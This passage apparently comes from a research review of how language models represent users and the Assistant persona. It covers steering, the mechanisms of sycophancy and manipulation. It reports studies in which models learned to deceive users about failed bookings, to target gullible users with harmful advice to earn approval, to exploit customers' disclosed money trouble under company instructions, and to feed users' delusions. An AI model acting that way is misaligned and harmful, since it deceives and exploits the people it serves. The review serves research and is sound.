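| Planning text, as if preparing an answer | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| A few tokens or nothing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

The gpt-oss models usually kept writing as the assistant even after a marker for the user's turn. A model can represent a person without being able to write that person's next message, so this behavior doesn't show that the models lack a separate representation of the user. Similarly, Llama-3.2-3B answered questions about users' ages poorly, even though a probe could read those ages accurately.

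The ability often appeared when Shekkizhar and colleagues changed the conditions. With more random sampling, Qwen3.5-27B wrote genuine follow-ups to 22% of the mathematics problems. When they cut off the end of the assistant's answer, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 1% to 55%, with messages such as "Complete your answer." Qwen3.5-27B's rate stayed at zero in that test.

The follow-up rate also depends on the questions, since someone who sets an exam question often has nothing to add after a correct answer. Even the small Qwen3.5-2B wrote genuine follow-ups 36.7% of the time on real health conversations, compared with 2% on expert science questions. The near-zero rates are therefore weak evidence of how well models anticipate users in ordinary chats.

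Training a model on only the assistant's turns can also change how it writes the user's turns, which bears on whether the two share machinery. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B further on collaborative conversations, but only on the assistant's side. Among the user turns the model wrote, the share that were genuine follow-ups rose from 1–2% to 46–48% on two of the benchmarks, although accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. A second version, trained with reinforcement learning, reached only 9–10% but kept its accuracy. The model may have learned something about collaboration that applies to both speakers, or just that conversations usually continue after the first answer.

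When researchers use models to simulate users, the Assistant persona also shows up in the simulated users' text. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) treats the user role as a direction and uses steering to study this bias.

### Several personas in one reply

The Assistant may not be the only persona active during its own turn. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tracked eight "reasoning personas" while four models worked through exam questions. The personas included an interpreter who restates the problem, a verifier who checks the work and an arbiter who commits to an answer. The researchers built a difference-of-means direction for each persona and measured the activations along it at every token. The interpreter direction was typically strongest at the start and the arbiter direction at the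 end.

The directions may not be specific to these personas, though. A second model labelled each paragraph with the persona its text best matched. In two of the four models, the directions predicted these labels less well than a fixed ranking of the personas by frequency. They also didn't clearly outperform eight random directions at predicting whether the final answer was correct.

Steering different personas at different stages raised accuracy in three models, by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 percentage points, but lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning. The smallest gain amounts to about four more correct answers out of 504 questions, so it could easily be chance.

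Herrmann and colleagues call the changing scores a "polylogue" but say that the term doesn't imply separate voices. A verifier is also more a way of working than a character with its own beliefs and values. The study therefore gives little reason to think that several characters take part in one reply.

### What a direct test would look like

If the user and the Assistant share trait directions, steering one trait should change both what the model infers about the user and how the Assistant behaves. If the model represents them with separate machinery, a vector built from the Assistant's behaviour should not change what the model infers about the user. The slot results suggest that the same vector may change inferences about the user when researchers add it during the user's message, and the Assistant's character when they add it during the reply.

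Hostility would be a good trait to test because a model that sees its user as more hostile should refuse more borderline requests, while a more malicious Assistant should refuse fewer. Researchers would also need to measure the model's revealed belief about the user and its view of a third person in the conversation. If everyone seems more hostile to the model after steering, the vector has changed how it reads people in general.

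Holmov and colleagues steered the user intent that a model infers, and several teams have steered the Assistant's traits, but nobody appears to have tested whether one vector can do both.

The closest experiment is in *Social Priors* (2026), which studied how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust in them. In a trust game, the amounts of money sent by different versions of Qwen3-32B differed by $1.66. Steering the original model at three layers, along persona directions built from Lu and colleagues' role and trait vectors, never changed the amount by more than $0.24.

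If the Assistant's character and the model's trust in users depended on the same directions, steering should have closed more of the gap. The result therefore counts against a simple version of the shared view, in which any change to the Assistant's persona also changes how the model represents the user. But the amount of money sent measures behavior, and a model could represent its user differently and still send the same sum. The directions also combined many roles and traits, so the user and the Assistant could still share a representation of a single trait, such as hostility.

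## How user and persona representations produce sycophancy

In sycophancy, the model registers what the user thinks or hopes to hear, and the Assistant goes along with it when it shouldn't. In factual sycophancy, the model endorses a false claim because the user appears to believe it, for example by agreeing that water is a chemical element. In social sycophancy, it validates the user's actions, feelings or framing when an honest assessment would not, for example by reassuring someone who has treated a friend badly.

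*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that a model is sycophantic only when the user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, the model moves toward it, and the move reduces accuracy, independent reasoning or needed correction. Ordinary kindness, such as comforting a grieving user, doesn't count, and neither does changing an answer because the user has supplied good evidence. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also distinguishes opinion sycophancy, in which the model gives up a neutral position to endorse the user's view.

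Sycophantic answers that look alike can have different causes. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. The answers were so similar that a text classifier identified the mode only 57.8% of the time, but a linear classifier separated the modes perfectly using activations from layer 14 onward. The linear classifier may have had an advantage because activations also carry information from the prompts.

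Training tends to reward sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) lists the usual reasons: the people who rate answers during training often favour those that side with the user, and many users also like an assistant that agrees with them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model update and attributed the sycophancy partly to giving too much weight to feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. The paper also argues mathematically that if users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, a model looks most reliable when its answers stay close to what users already believe.

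These incentives don't determine what the model learns from them. There are three main possibilities:

- The model misjudges what the user wants, and takes someone who wants an assessment for someone who wants comfort.
- The Assistant is a flatterer, who would please users even if it knew that they wanted the truth.
- The model gives too much weight to whatever its context asserts, so it would also adopt a false claim from a stranger or a textbook.

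### What models assume the user wants

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, tested whether models misjudge their users. They asked models to state their assumptions about the user, which the paper calls verbalised assumptions. In the open-ended version, the model gives three possible descriptions of the user, each with a probability. When one user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 to frustration with exclusivity, 0.3 to a wish for justification and 0.2 to rebellion against rules.

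The test material included requests for personal advice, messages about conflicts with other people, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues used only Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong. In these three datasets, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' assumptions and appeared in 12% to 16% of responses. In ordinary chats, the most common phrases mostly concerned creative writing.

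For a more precise measure, the models scored nine assumptions from 0 to 1. Five came from a psychological classification of the kinds of support people seek, and Cheng and colleagues added four that they expected to matter for sycophancy:

| Expected to increase sycophancy | Expected to reduce sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The user wants emotional support | The user wants information and guidance |
| The user wants company | The user wants practical help |
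| The user wants to belong to a group | The user wants objectivity |
| The user wants validation | |
| The user is right | |
| The user knows more about the situation than the model | |

The largest models' scores agreed moderately well with those of human annotators (AUC about 0.72). Models that scored higher on assuming the user wanted emotional support tended to give more validating answers (a correlation of 0.62), and those that scored higher on assuming the user was right tended to accept the user's framing more (0.47).

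However, asking a model for its assumptions could make its next answer more sycophantic. So an assumption the model states may come partly from the question, as Choi and colleagues found with some of their follow-up questions about users.

### Steering the assumptions

Cheng and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the nine scores from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the prompt. The probes explained 64% of the variance on average in the larger model and 50% in the smaller one. They achieved some of this by telling trivia questions apart from relationship problems, but they also separated high scores from low ones within a dataset (average AUC above 0.81 and 0.72).

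Many of the scores came from other models. If a probe predicts Gemini's assumptions from Llama's activations, those activations contain the information Gemini used, but Llama may not have made the same assumptions. The scores from Llama 70B were the easiest to predict in both models, which suggests that the probes picked up something specific to Llama.

To test whether the assumptions affect the answers, the researchers added each probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for three kinds of social sycophancy:

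- Validation means emotionally endorsing the user's perspective. It rose when they steered toward the assumptions in the left column of the table, and fell when they steered toward a wish for information or practical help.
- Indirectness means hedging or giving vague suggestions instead of clear statements. It rose with the assumptions in the left column, but steering toward information or practical help had no significant effect.
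- Framing means accepting a flawed premise. It fell when they steered toward information or practical help, but only slightly.

Most of the rank correlations between steering strength and sycophancy were above 0.89. A rank correlation measures only how consistently sycophancy rises as steering gets stronger, so it can be high even when the effect is small, as with framing.

Contrary to the hypothesis, steering toward the assumption that the user wants objectivity made the answers more indirect for all but one of the probes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model less concerned with objectivity gives more opinionated and more direct answers. An "objective" answer may lay out both sides without giving a verdict, which the judge would count as hedging. The researchers left this assumption out of the later analyses after seeing the result, so the neat division between the remaining assumptions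 partly reflects that choice.

A plain instruction to be objective can make a model more sycophantic. *THESIS-MoE* (Hassani, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a user's stated opinion shifted the answers of three open models. Telling the models to answer objectively increased the shift by 8% to 29%.

Steering the assumptions reduced social sycophancy about as much as steering with directions trained on the sycophancy ratings, but it did less damage to the answers. It lowered the score from a program that rates general answer quality by about 10% at most, while the sycophancy directions lowered it by more than 50%. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the assumptions are an intermediate step toward a sycophantic answer.

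But a cleaner intervention doesn't necessarily act on an earlier cause. The added direction was active while the model wrote its reply, so it may have made the Assistant warmer without changing the model's belief about what the user wanted. Researchers could separate these effects by steering only at the tokens of the user's message and then measuring the model's revealed belief about what the user wants.

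Steering the assumptions had weak and inconsistent effects on factual errors. Llama 70B became less accurate on trivia questions when it was steered to assume that the user knew more, and a stronger assumption that the user wanted objectivity was associated with more factual sycophancy overall. The effects were also small on questions that contained false beliefs about cancer. Cheng and colleagues point out that no assumption about the user can supply medical knowledge the model lacks. Missing knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the results on trivia questions that a model answers correctly when no one suggests a wrong answer.

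### The gap between what people expect of AI and of each other

Models often assume that people want reassurance. Cheng and colleagues think that models learned this from conversations between people, who do often want reassurance from one another, but that people want something different from an AI.

They tested the second part of this with crowdworkers. One group imagined asking an AI system a question and chose the kind of support they would mainly expect. The other group saw the same questions presented as messages to a person and chose what the asker was mainly seeking. Both groups chose between information, esteem support (such as validation or encouragement) and emotional support.

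For questions worded to hint at a wish for validation, 94% of choices in the human condition were for esteem or emotional support, compared with 58% in the AI condition. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models' average score for "the user wants validation" was above 0.72.

The two groups answered slightly different questions, which could account for part of the gap. One group said what a stranger was seeking, and the other said what they themselves would expect. Someone might want comfort but expect only information from a machine. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that stated expectations may differ from what people prefer.

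Even with an AI, 58% of choices for these questions were for esteem or emotional support, so a model that assumes its user wants reassurance is often right. Its answer is still sycophantic if it comforts a user who was in the wrong without telling them so. Correcting the model's representation of the user would not fix such cases.

### When the assumption doesn't lead to flattery

*Social Priors*, the study that used trust games, also tested how closely assumptions and flattery are linked. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of invented articles, forum threads and reports about how people use AI. The sets covered the same tasks but attributed different motives to most users: helping others, exploiting others, legitimately advancing themselves, or just finishing the task. Given 300 requests for advice, the original model and the four fine-tuned versions stated their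 assumptions about the user before answering.

In four of the five models, the assumption that the user wanted validation correlated with a more validating answer. The correlation was 0.31 in the original model and between 0.15 and 0.35 in three of the fine-tuned versions. Even at 0.35, the assumption accounts for only about 12% of the variation in validation. All five models are versions of Qwen3-32B, so their results are not fully independent.

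The link disappeared in the version trained on stories of exploitative users (a correlation of −0.02). This model's scores for its own assumptions leaned the most toward users wanting validation rather than objectivity, but its answers were the least sycophantic of all on validation, indirectness and framing. When one user didn't feel like helping her husband negotiate a discount on a car repair, the original model described her as seeking emotional balance in the relationship, while this version described her as using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage."

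A model can therefore recognise that a user wants validation and decline to give it. This fits the view that sycophancy depends on the Assistant's own dispositions as well as on what it assumes about the user. But the fine-tuning changed both. The same version also scored higher for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, so it may have been less accommodating to anyone, whatever it assumed about them.

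### Whether the Assistant is a flatterer

If sycophancy is part of the Assistant's character, then changing that character should change how sycophantic it is. Steering with a sycophancy persona vector, built from answers written under instructions to agree with the user or to be honest, has this effect. This shows that the Assistant can be made more or less agreeable along a single direction, but not that the model uses this direction when it flatters someone in an ordinary chat. Similarly, Vetter and colleagues found that features that could cause misalignment didn't always account for it in the fine-tuned models.

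A sycophancy direction may also be a direction for agreement in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) built a difference-of-means direction from casually worded prompts and tested it on both correct and false claims. Steering against this direction also made the model agree less often with correct statements of hard facts, by 30% with neutral wording and 3% with casual wording.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that sycophancy is a stable trait, because the rate of sycophantic agreement depended heavily on how the prompt was phrased. Without steering, the rate was 93% with casual wording, 5% with neutral wording and 2% when the prompt was framed for an expert.

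In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to give the Assistant a less agreeable character without using any examples of sycophancy. They took the vectors that Lu and colleagues had extracted for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, measured each relative to the default Assistant, and added them to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. In the test, the user stated a view on a philosophical question, and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that view.

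On average, the three vectors reduced the preference for the user's answer 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector did in Gemma, and 98% in Qwen. Their cosine similarities with the purpose-built vector were below 0.17 in absolute value, so several different directions can make a model less agreeable.

The results support the flatterer explanation less than those percentages suggest:

- Gemma chose the user's answer only 59.7% of the time without steering, and choosing at random would give 50%.
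- In Qwen, random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy on average. The three roles did better than the random vectors by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model at all.
- Vectors for conciliatory roles, such as a peacekeeper, didn't reliably increase sycophancy. In Qwen, which already agreed 84% of the time, there was little room for an increase, but Gemma had plenty.

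Kelkar and colleagues also checked that the skeptic and judge vectors didn't make Qwen dispute everything. The steered model responded correctly to all 16 factual claims they tried, half of which were false. But it had done so before steering too, so the test can't show whether a more critical persona would fix factual sycophancy.

There is better evidence that the Assistant has a habit of comforting people. Danilov and colleagues found a feature for validating feelings in Gemma 3 4B that is almost constantly active. This habit could produce social sycophancy whenever a message expresses a feeling, but there is no obvious reason it would make a model get a chemistry question wrong.

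### Following claims from any source

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy has less to do with pleasing the user than people assume. They think it happens when a model gives an unsupported assertion too much weight during in-context updating, the process of revising its answer in light of new information in the conversation. Models need this process, for example, to use a search result that corrects outdated knowledge.

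Researchers gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer, varying only the source of the claim. Models followed the claim much more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than from the user. When the prompt included the source's record of past accuracy, a better record made the models more likely to follow the source. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

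An unsupported claim persuaded models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, which suggests that models defer to users a little more than the evidence alone would explain.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please someone who was watching. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief had a similar effect either way. This is evidence against a deliberate attempt to win approval during the conversation, but a habit of agreeing learned in training might persist whoever was watching.

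A model that treats users' claims as evidence should also defer to users more often on subjects it knows less well, and this seems to happen. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* cites a finding that models adopt wrong answers from self-described experts more often in international law than in elementary mathematics.

### The heads that carry the user's opinion

Sixing Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how a user's stated opinion changes an answer inside three open models (*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*). Their main experiments used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly until the user added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)."

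They ran each question with and without the opinion, then copied the last token's activation from the plain run into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time. To measure how far this restored the correct answer, they calculated

recovery = (d_patched − d_opinion) / (d_plain − d_opinion)

where d is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer. Suppose d is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it, and 1 after copying. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so that layer's activation accounts for half of the shift.

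A control swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter without stating any opinion. Here, copying had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. With a stated opinion, recovery began around layer 12. Information about the opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model settles on an answer.

Much of this information passes through a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. In Llama, replacing the output of four of these "opinion heads" with their output from the plain run reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% of the selected questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

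The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's favoured option, which later layers use to look up the answer. They don't simply copy the letter or word that the user mentions, since eight of the top ten heads were the same when the questions had no lettered options, and again when the user only described the answer, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of hydrogen. Copying an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying an answer-retrieving head's output did.

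When the user pushed back without suggesting an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the top ten heads were the same as when the user suggested one. Several of the others strongly encoded the model's original correct answer, and Sixing Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it.

Seven of Llama's top ten opinion heads were already among the top ten in its base model, which has had no chat training. The prompt for this comparison asserted a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone, so these heads can respond even when an assertion isn't tied to a particular user. In the chat model, the ten strongest heads had more than twice as much effect as the same heads in the base model (0.116 compared with 0.051 on the recovery scale), while the heads that retrieve answers were equally strong in both. Chat training therefore seems to strengthen an existing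 tendency to follow assertions, as one would expect if it rewards agreement.

### What suppressing sycophancy takes with it

If a model uses the same machinery to follow users and to accept corrections, then suppressing one should weaken the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by setting 1,000 of each model's billions of weights to zero. To choose them, they estimated how much removing each weight w would increase the model's loss ℓ on 512 sycophantic answers. A higher loss means that the answer becomes less likely, and to a first approximation the change is

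−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

They protected weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then removed the highest-scoring weights among the rest. None of the examples used to choose the weights involved an outside source or a correct suggestion.

Removing the weights reduced the share of answers that gave way to the user from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen, on new questions with the same kinds of wording. Scores on most general tests changed little. But the models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when these were right. The table gives the average shift toward the suggested answer, in log-odds:

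| Suggested answer | Source | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (model was wrong) | User | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Correct (model was wrong) | Reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Wrong (model was right) | User | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Wrong (model was right) | Reliable source | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |

In Llama, the edit reduced the influence of reliable corrections by 53% and that of users' false suggestions by only 35%. The edit worked better in Qwen, where it reduced the influence of reliable corrections by 25% and that of false suggestions by 42%.

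The machinery is only partly shared. When Shapira and colleagues selected the weights again using only claims from reliable sources, 30% to 39% were the same as before. The overlap was 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples, and about 1% when they selected weights for recalling facts. A more precise edit might therefore reduce sycophancy with fewer side effects.

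The same trade-off appears without any editing. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, while the figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. A test that measured only sycophancy would rate Opus 5 as far better, even though Opus 5 also ignored many good corrections. System prompts that warned against agreeing with the user made models less likely to follow reliable sources as well.

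### Sycophancy in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the user's suggestion more time to take effect. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences that commit a model to the user's wrong answer. Four small reasoning models answered science questions at the end of a conversation in which the user described a personal stake or some uncertainty and then suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko had each model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before every sentence and 20 times from just after it, and calculated

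importance = share correct without the sentence − share correct with it

A sycophantic anchor is a sentence with an importance of at least 0.5. In one example, the user mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. The model reasoned correctly until it referred to this detail and began "leaning towards tidal waves," the user's wrong answer.

The study includes the text baseline that many probe studies lack. Duszenko compared linear probes on the activations with a classifier that used only the frequencies of words in the sentence. These are the accuracies with a lower importance threshold of 0.2, where guessing would give 50%:

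| Model | Activation probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Of the four models, the probe is clearly more accurate than the text-based method only in Llama, and it is less accurate in Falcon. At the stricter threshold of 0.5, it leads by 5.1 and 3.1 points in the two Qwen models. Falcon combines a transformer with a different kind of network, and Duszenko suggests that it may store the information in parts that the probe didn't read. These results suggest that using activations would considerably improve sycophancy monitoring in Llama, but that using only the written reasoning would work better in Falcon.

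The probes were right 55% to 68% of the time at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and 73% to 78% of the time at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up as the model reasons. This is compatible with the opinion heads passing on the user's opinion before the answer begins, because a model can represent an opinion early while whether it adopts that opinion can be determined later.

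The anchors also hint at motive. Claude Opus 4.5 sorted the Llama model's anchors into six types. The most common (41%) was plausible but false reasoning, and in another 22% the model treated the user's suggestion as a constraint on the answer. Only 6% put validating the user ahead of being correct, so the wish to please rarely appeared in the written reasoning in this sample, though such reasoning can leave out what drives an answer.

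### Which explanation fits which kind

The best explanation for factual sycophancy when the user names an answer is that the model gives too much weight to its context. This explains why other sources also influence the model, why opinion heads already exist in the base model, and why suppressing sycophancy also causes the loss of useful corrections. But users have more influence than neutral strangers, and chat training strengthens the opinion heads, so models seem to have learned some extra deference to users. The explanation fits less well when the user asks "Are you sure?", because the user gives no answer for the model to adopt and different heads produce much of the effect.

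This explanation doesn't extend to social sycophancy. The edit that made Llama and Qwen less responsive to factual claims had no consistent effect on how much they validated users in personal matters. The average rate of social sycophancy on open-ended advice questions fell from 93.7% to 92.7% in Llama and from 96.3% to 94.7% in Qwen. These rates count each answer as sycophantic or not, so they could miss a change from effusive praise to mild approval. But steering the assumptions about what the user wants had clear effects on social sycophancy and weak ones on factual errors. Together, these results suggest that the two kinds of sycophancy have different causes.

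Social sycophancy probably involves both misjudging the user and having a flattering character. The model's assumptions about the user affect how much reassurance it offers, and the Assistant's character affects whether it lets reassurance replace an honest assessment. The Qwen version that expected users to be exploitative shows that an assumption about the user isn't enough by itself to produce sycophancy. No experiment has changed what a model assumes about its user while holding the Assistant's character fixed, so their relative importance is unknown.

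The cause of agreement with users' opinions is less clear. Giving the model a more skeptical character reduced this agreement, at least in Gemma, which suggests that the Assistant persona is responsible. But Hassani and colleagues, who also used questions about opinions, traced much of the effect of a user's stated view to a few components in the middle and later layers, including between eight and thirteen attention heads in each model. That looks more like how a factual claim changes an answer. Attributing the same opinion to someone outside the conversation would help distinguish these explanations, because flattery would not explain agreement with that person.

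## What user modelling contributes to manipulation

Whereas a sycophantic model moves toward the user's view, a manipulative one moves the user toward some outcome by bypassing their judgement. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an airline customer asks a chatbot whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without further instructions, the model recommends the refund in all 20 samples. When the airline privately tells the model to promote the voucher, it recommends the voucher "considering how tight things are right now."

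The answer is manipulative because it presents the customer's money trouble as a reason to accept less money. Mentioning the customer's budget would be ordinary tailoring if it led to the refund, and praising the voucher's real advantages would be ordinary salesmanship. Flattery can also be manipulative, for example if a model has learned to use it to win approval.

### The con artist's argument

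*Language Models Model Us*, in which GPT-3.5 inferred facts about people from their essays, gives the standard argument for why user models matter to manipulation. A con artist who makes a single claim the victim finds unbelievable may lose the victim's trust for good. Keeping up a complicated lie therefore takes a detailed picture of the victim and their beliefs, and *Language Models Model Us* argues that a deceptive AI system would need one too.

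For a user model to contribute to manipulation in this way, four things have to happen:

1. The model infers a weakness, such as loneliness or gullibility, from the conversation.
2. It represents that weakness in its activations.
3. Its answers depend on the representation.
4. Exploiting the weakness pays, because training rewards it or because it works better on people.

Some manipulation needs none of this, since a lie that works on everyone requires no model of anyone in particular.

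### Inferring and representing a weakness

Given about 300 words from a dating profile, GPT-3.5 identified the writer's gender 86% of the time and whether they had a college education 79% of the time, compared with 50% and 56% for a baseline that used only each group's frequency. It did worse than the baseline on sexual orientation. The project didn't test credulity or trust, which would be more useful to a con artist but are harder to measure.

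Susceptibility may also be less stable than age or gender. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance on comparable tasks changed with the framing of the message, such as an appeal to authority or urgency. A manipulative model might therefore gain more from tracking how someone is reacting than from building a profile of them.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for information of this kind in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. They trained linear probes on conversations generated by GPT-4o to identify whether an attempt at persuasion succeeded, what personality the listener had, and whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. They then applied the probes to real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

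The probe for success worked best about halfway through, on the turns where listeners usually said whether they would donate, so it was mostly detecting a decision they had already announced. For personality, neither the probes nor prompting a model was best for every trait. Low agreeableness or high neuroticism scores in turns 3 to 5 identified many of the people who weren't persuaded. But in one conversation the neuroticism score was highest when the listener was refusing to donate, so the score may have reflected the refusal rather than the listener's personality. High agreeableness and low neuroticism scores, which would help a manipulator find an easy target, didn't reliably identify people who were persuaded.

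Llama read these conversations but didn't take part in them. Jaipersaud and colleagues also didn't steer the model, so the study can't show that a persuader's answers depend on such information.

### Learning to target susceptible users

The best-known evidence that training can reward a model for targeting particular users comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as wanting to take drugs again. "Gameable" users rewarded the model for encouraging the urge, and the others rewarded good advice. Each user had a short background, and the gameable users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

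Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. A made-up example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose gameable users approve of 90% of harmful answers and 30% of good ones, while other users approve of 10% and 80%. Good advice for everyone earns approval 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 80% = 79.0% of the time, and harmful advice for everyone earns it 11.6% of the time. Giving harmful advice to gameable users and good advice to the rest earns it 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 80% = 80.2% of the time. A model can get this small gain of 1.2 percentage points only by telling the two groups apart.

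This is good evidence for the third and fourth steps, but weaker evidence that the model represented gullibility. The result also held when the backgrounds didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, so any cue that separated the groups may have been enough to produce it. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a hidden trigger is present.

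In another of their settings, the model needed no such cue to deceive users. When a booking tool failed, users couldn't see the error, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Filtering the training data with a second model stopped most of the lying, but the first model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

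Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the targeting. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. When the researchers had a model reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being good for the user. Written reasoning is an unreliable guide here too, just as Claude's reasoning seldom mentioned that it had recognised a well-known user.

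Training on user feedback also produced harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But every user was simulated, and there seems to be no direct replication with newer models or real people. OpenAI's withdrawn 2025 update showed that feedback from real users can make a deployed model more sycophantic in general, but not that it can teach a model to single out susceptible users.

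### Exploiting what users disclose

Jiang and colleagues ran the closest later test, with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions. They did not train the models further. For each decision, they first found which option a model recommended by default, then used a company's system prompt to instruct it to promote the other one. Customers disclosed a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or stated the opposite.

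Two judge models marked an answer as exploitative if it used the customer's disclosure as a reason to take the company's option, to decide immediately or to stop asking other people. Jiang and colleagues then calculated

τ = (V_goal − V_none) − (C_goal − C_none)

where V is the rate of exploitation for vulnerable customers and C the rate for the comparison group, with and without the company's goal. If the goal raised exploitation from 2% to 20% for people short of money and from 1% to 9% for people with plenty, τ would be 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points.

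Fourteen models promoted the company's option, and 12 of them used people's distress or money trouble to do it. Across the nine open models, τ was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest figures, 19.4 and 21.6. The most common tactic with people short of money was to present a cost as a saving or an investment.

Other vulnerabilities had no such effect. The open models were 3.4 points less likely to exploit a customer's lack of knowledge than a customer's claim to be knowledgeable, and whether the customer had anyone to ask made no difference. So the models could exploit a customer's strengths as well as weaknesses.

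Information about a user can also protect them. GPT-5.4-mini exploited money trouble 6.7 points less than the opposite circumstance, and in one case it advised a customer short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the company's option.

These results mainly concern the third step. The customers stated their circumstances, so the models had little to infer, and the company supplied the motive. The study didn't test whether customers would follow the models' advice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) that did test this. When GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective, the odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and people still rated the advisers as helpful.

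### What happened in delusional spirals

Some of the most serious reported harms come from long conversations in which a chatbot reinforced a user's delusions. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. They used Gemini to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21% the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

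After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Someone who is already attached is likely both to say so and to keep talking, so this doesn't show that the chatbots used affection to prolong conversations. But in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too.

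In a study of models' assumptions about what users want, Cheng and colleagues examined eight transcripts from six such users, each with more than 500 turns. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B score what the user was seeking. All three gave higher scores to assumptions linked to sycophancy, especially that the user wanted emotional support, company or a sense of belonging, than to those linked to information and practical help. The sycophancy-linked scores rose over the conversation in GPT-4o and Gemini (rank correlations above 0.65). In Llama, both sets of scores fell, possibly because it handles long texts less well.

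A rising score could be correct, since a person who is becoming isolated may well want more support. The rise could also be a result of the spiral rather than a cause. The scores come from asking models about transcripts, so they don't measure what the original chatbot represented at the time.

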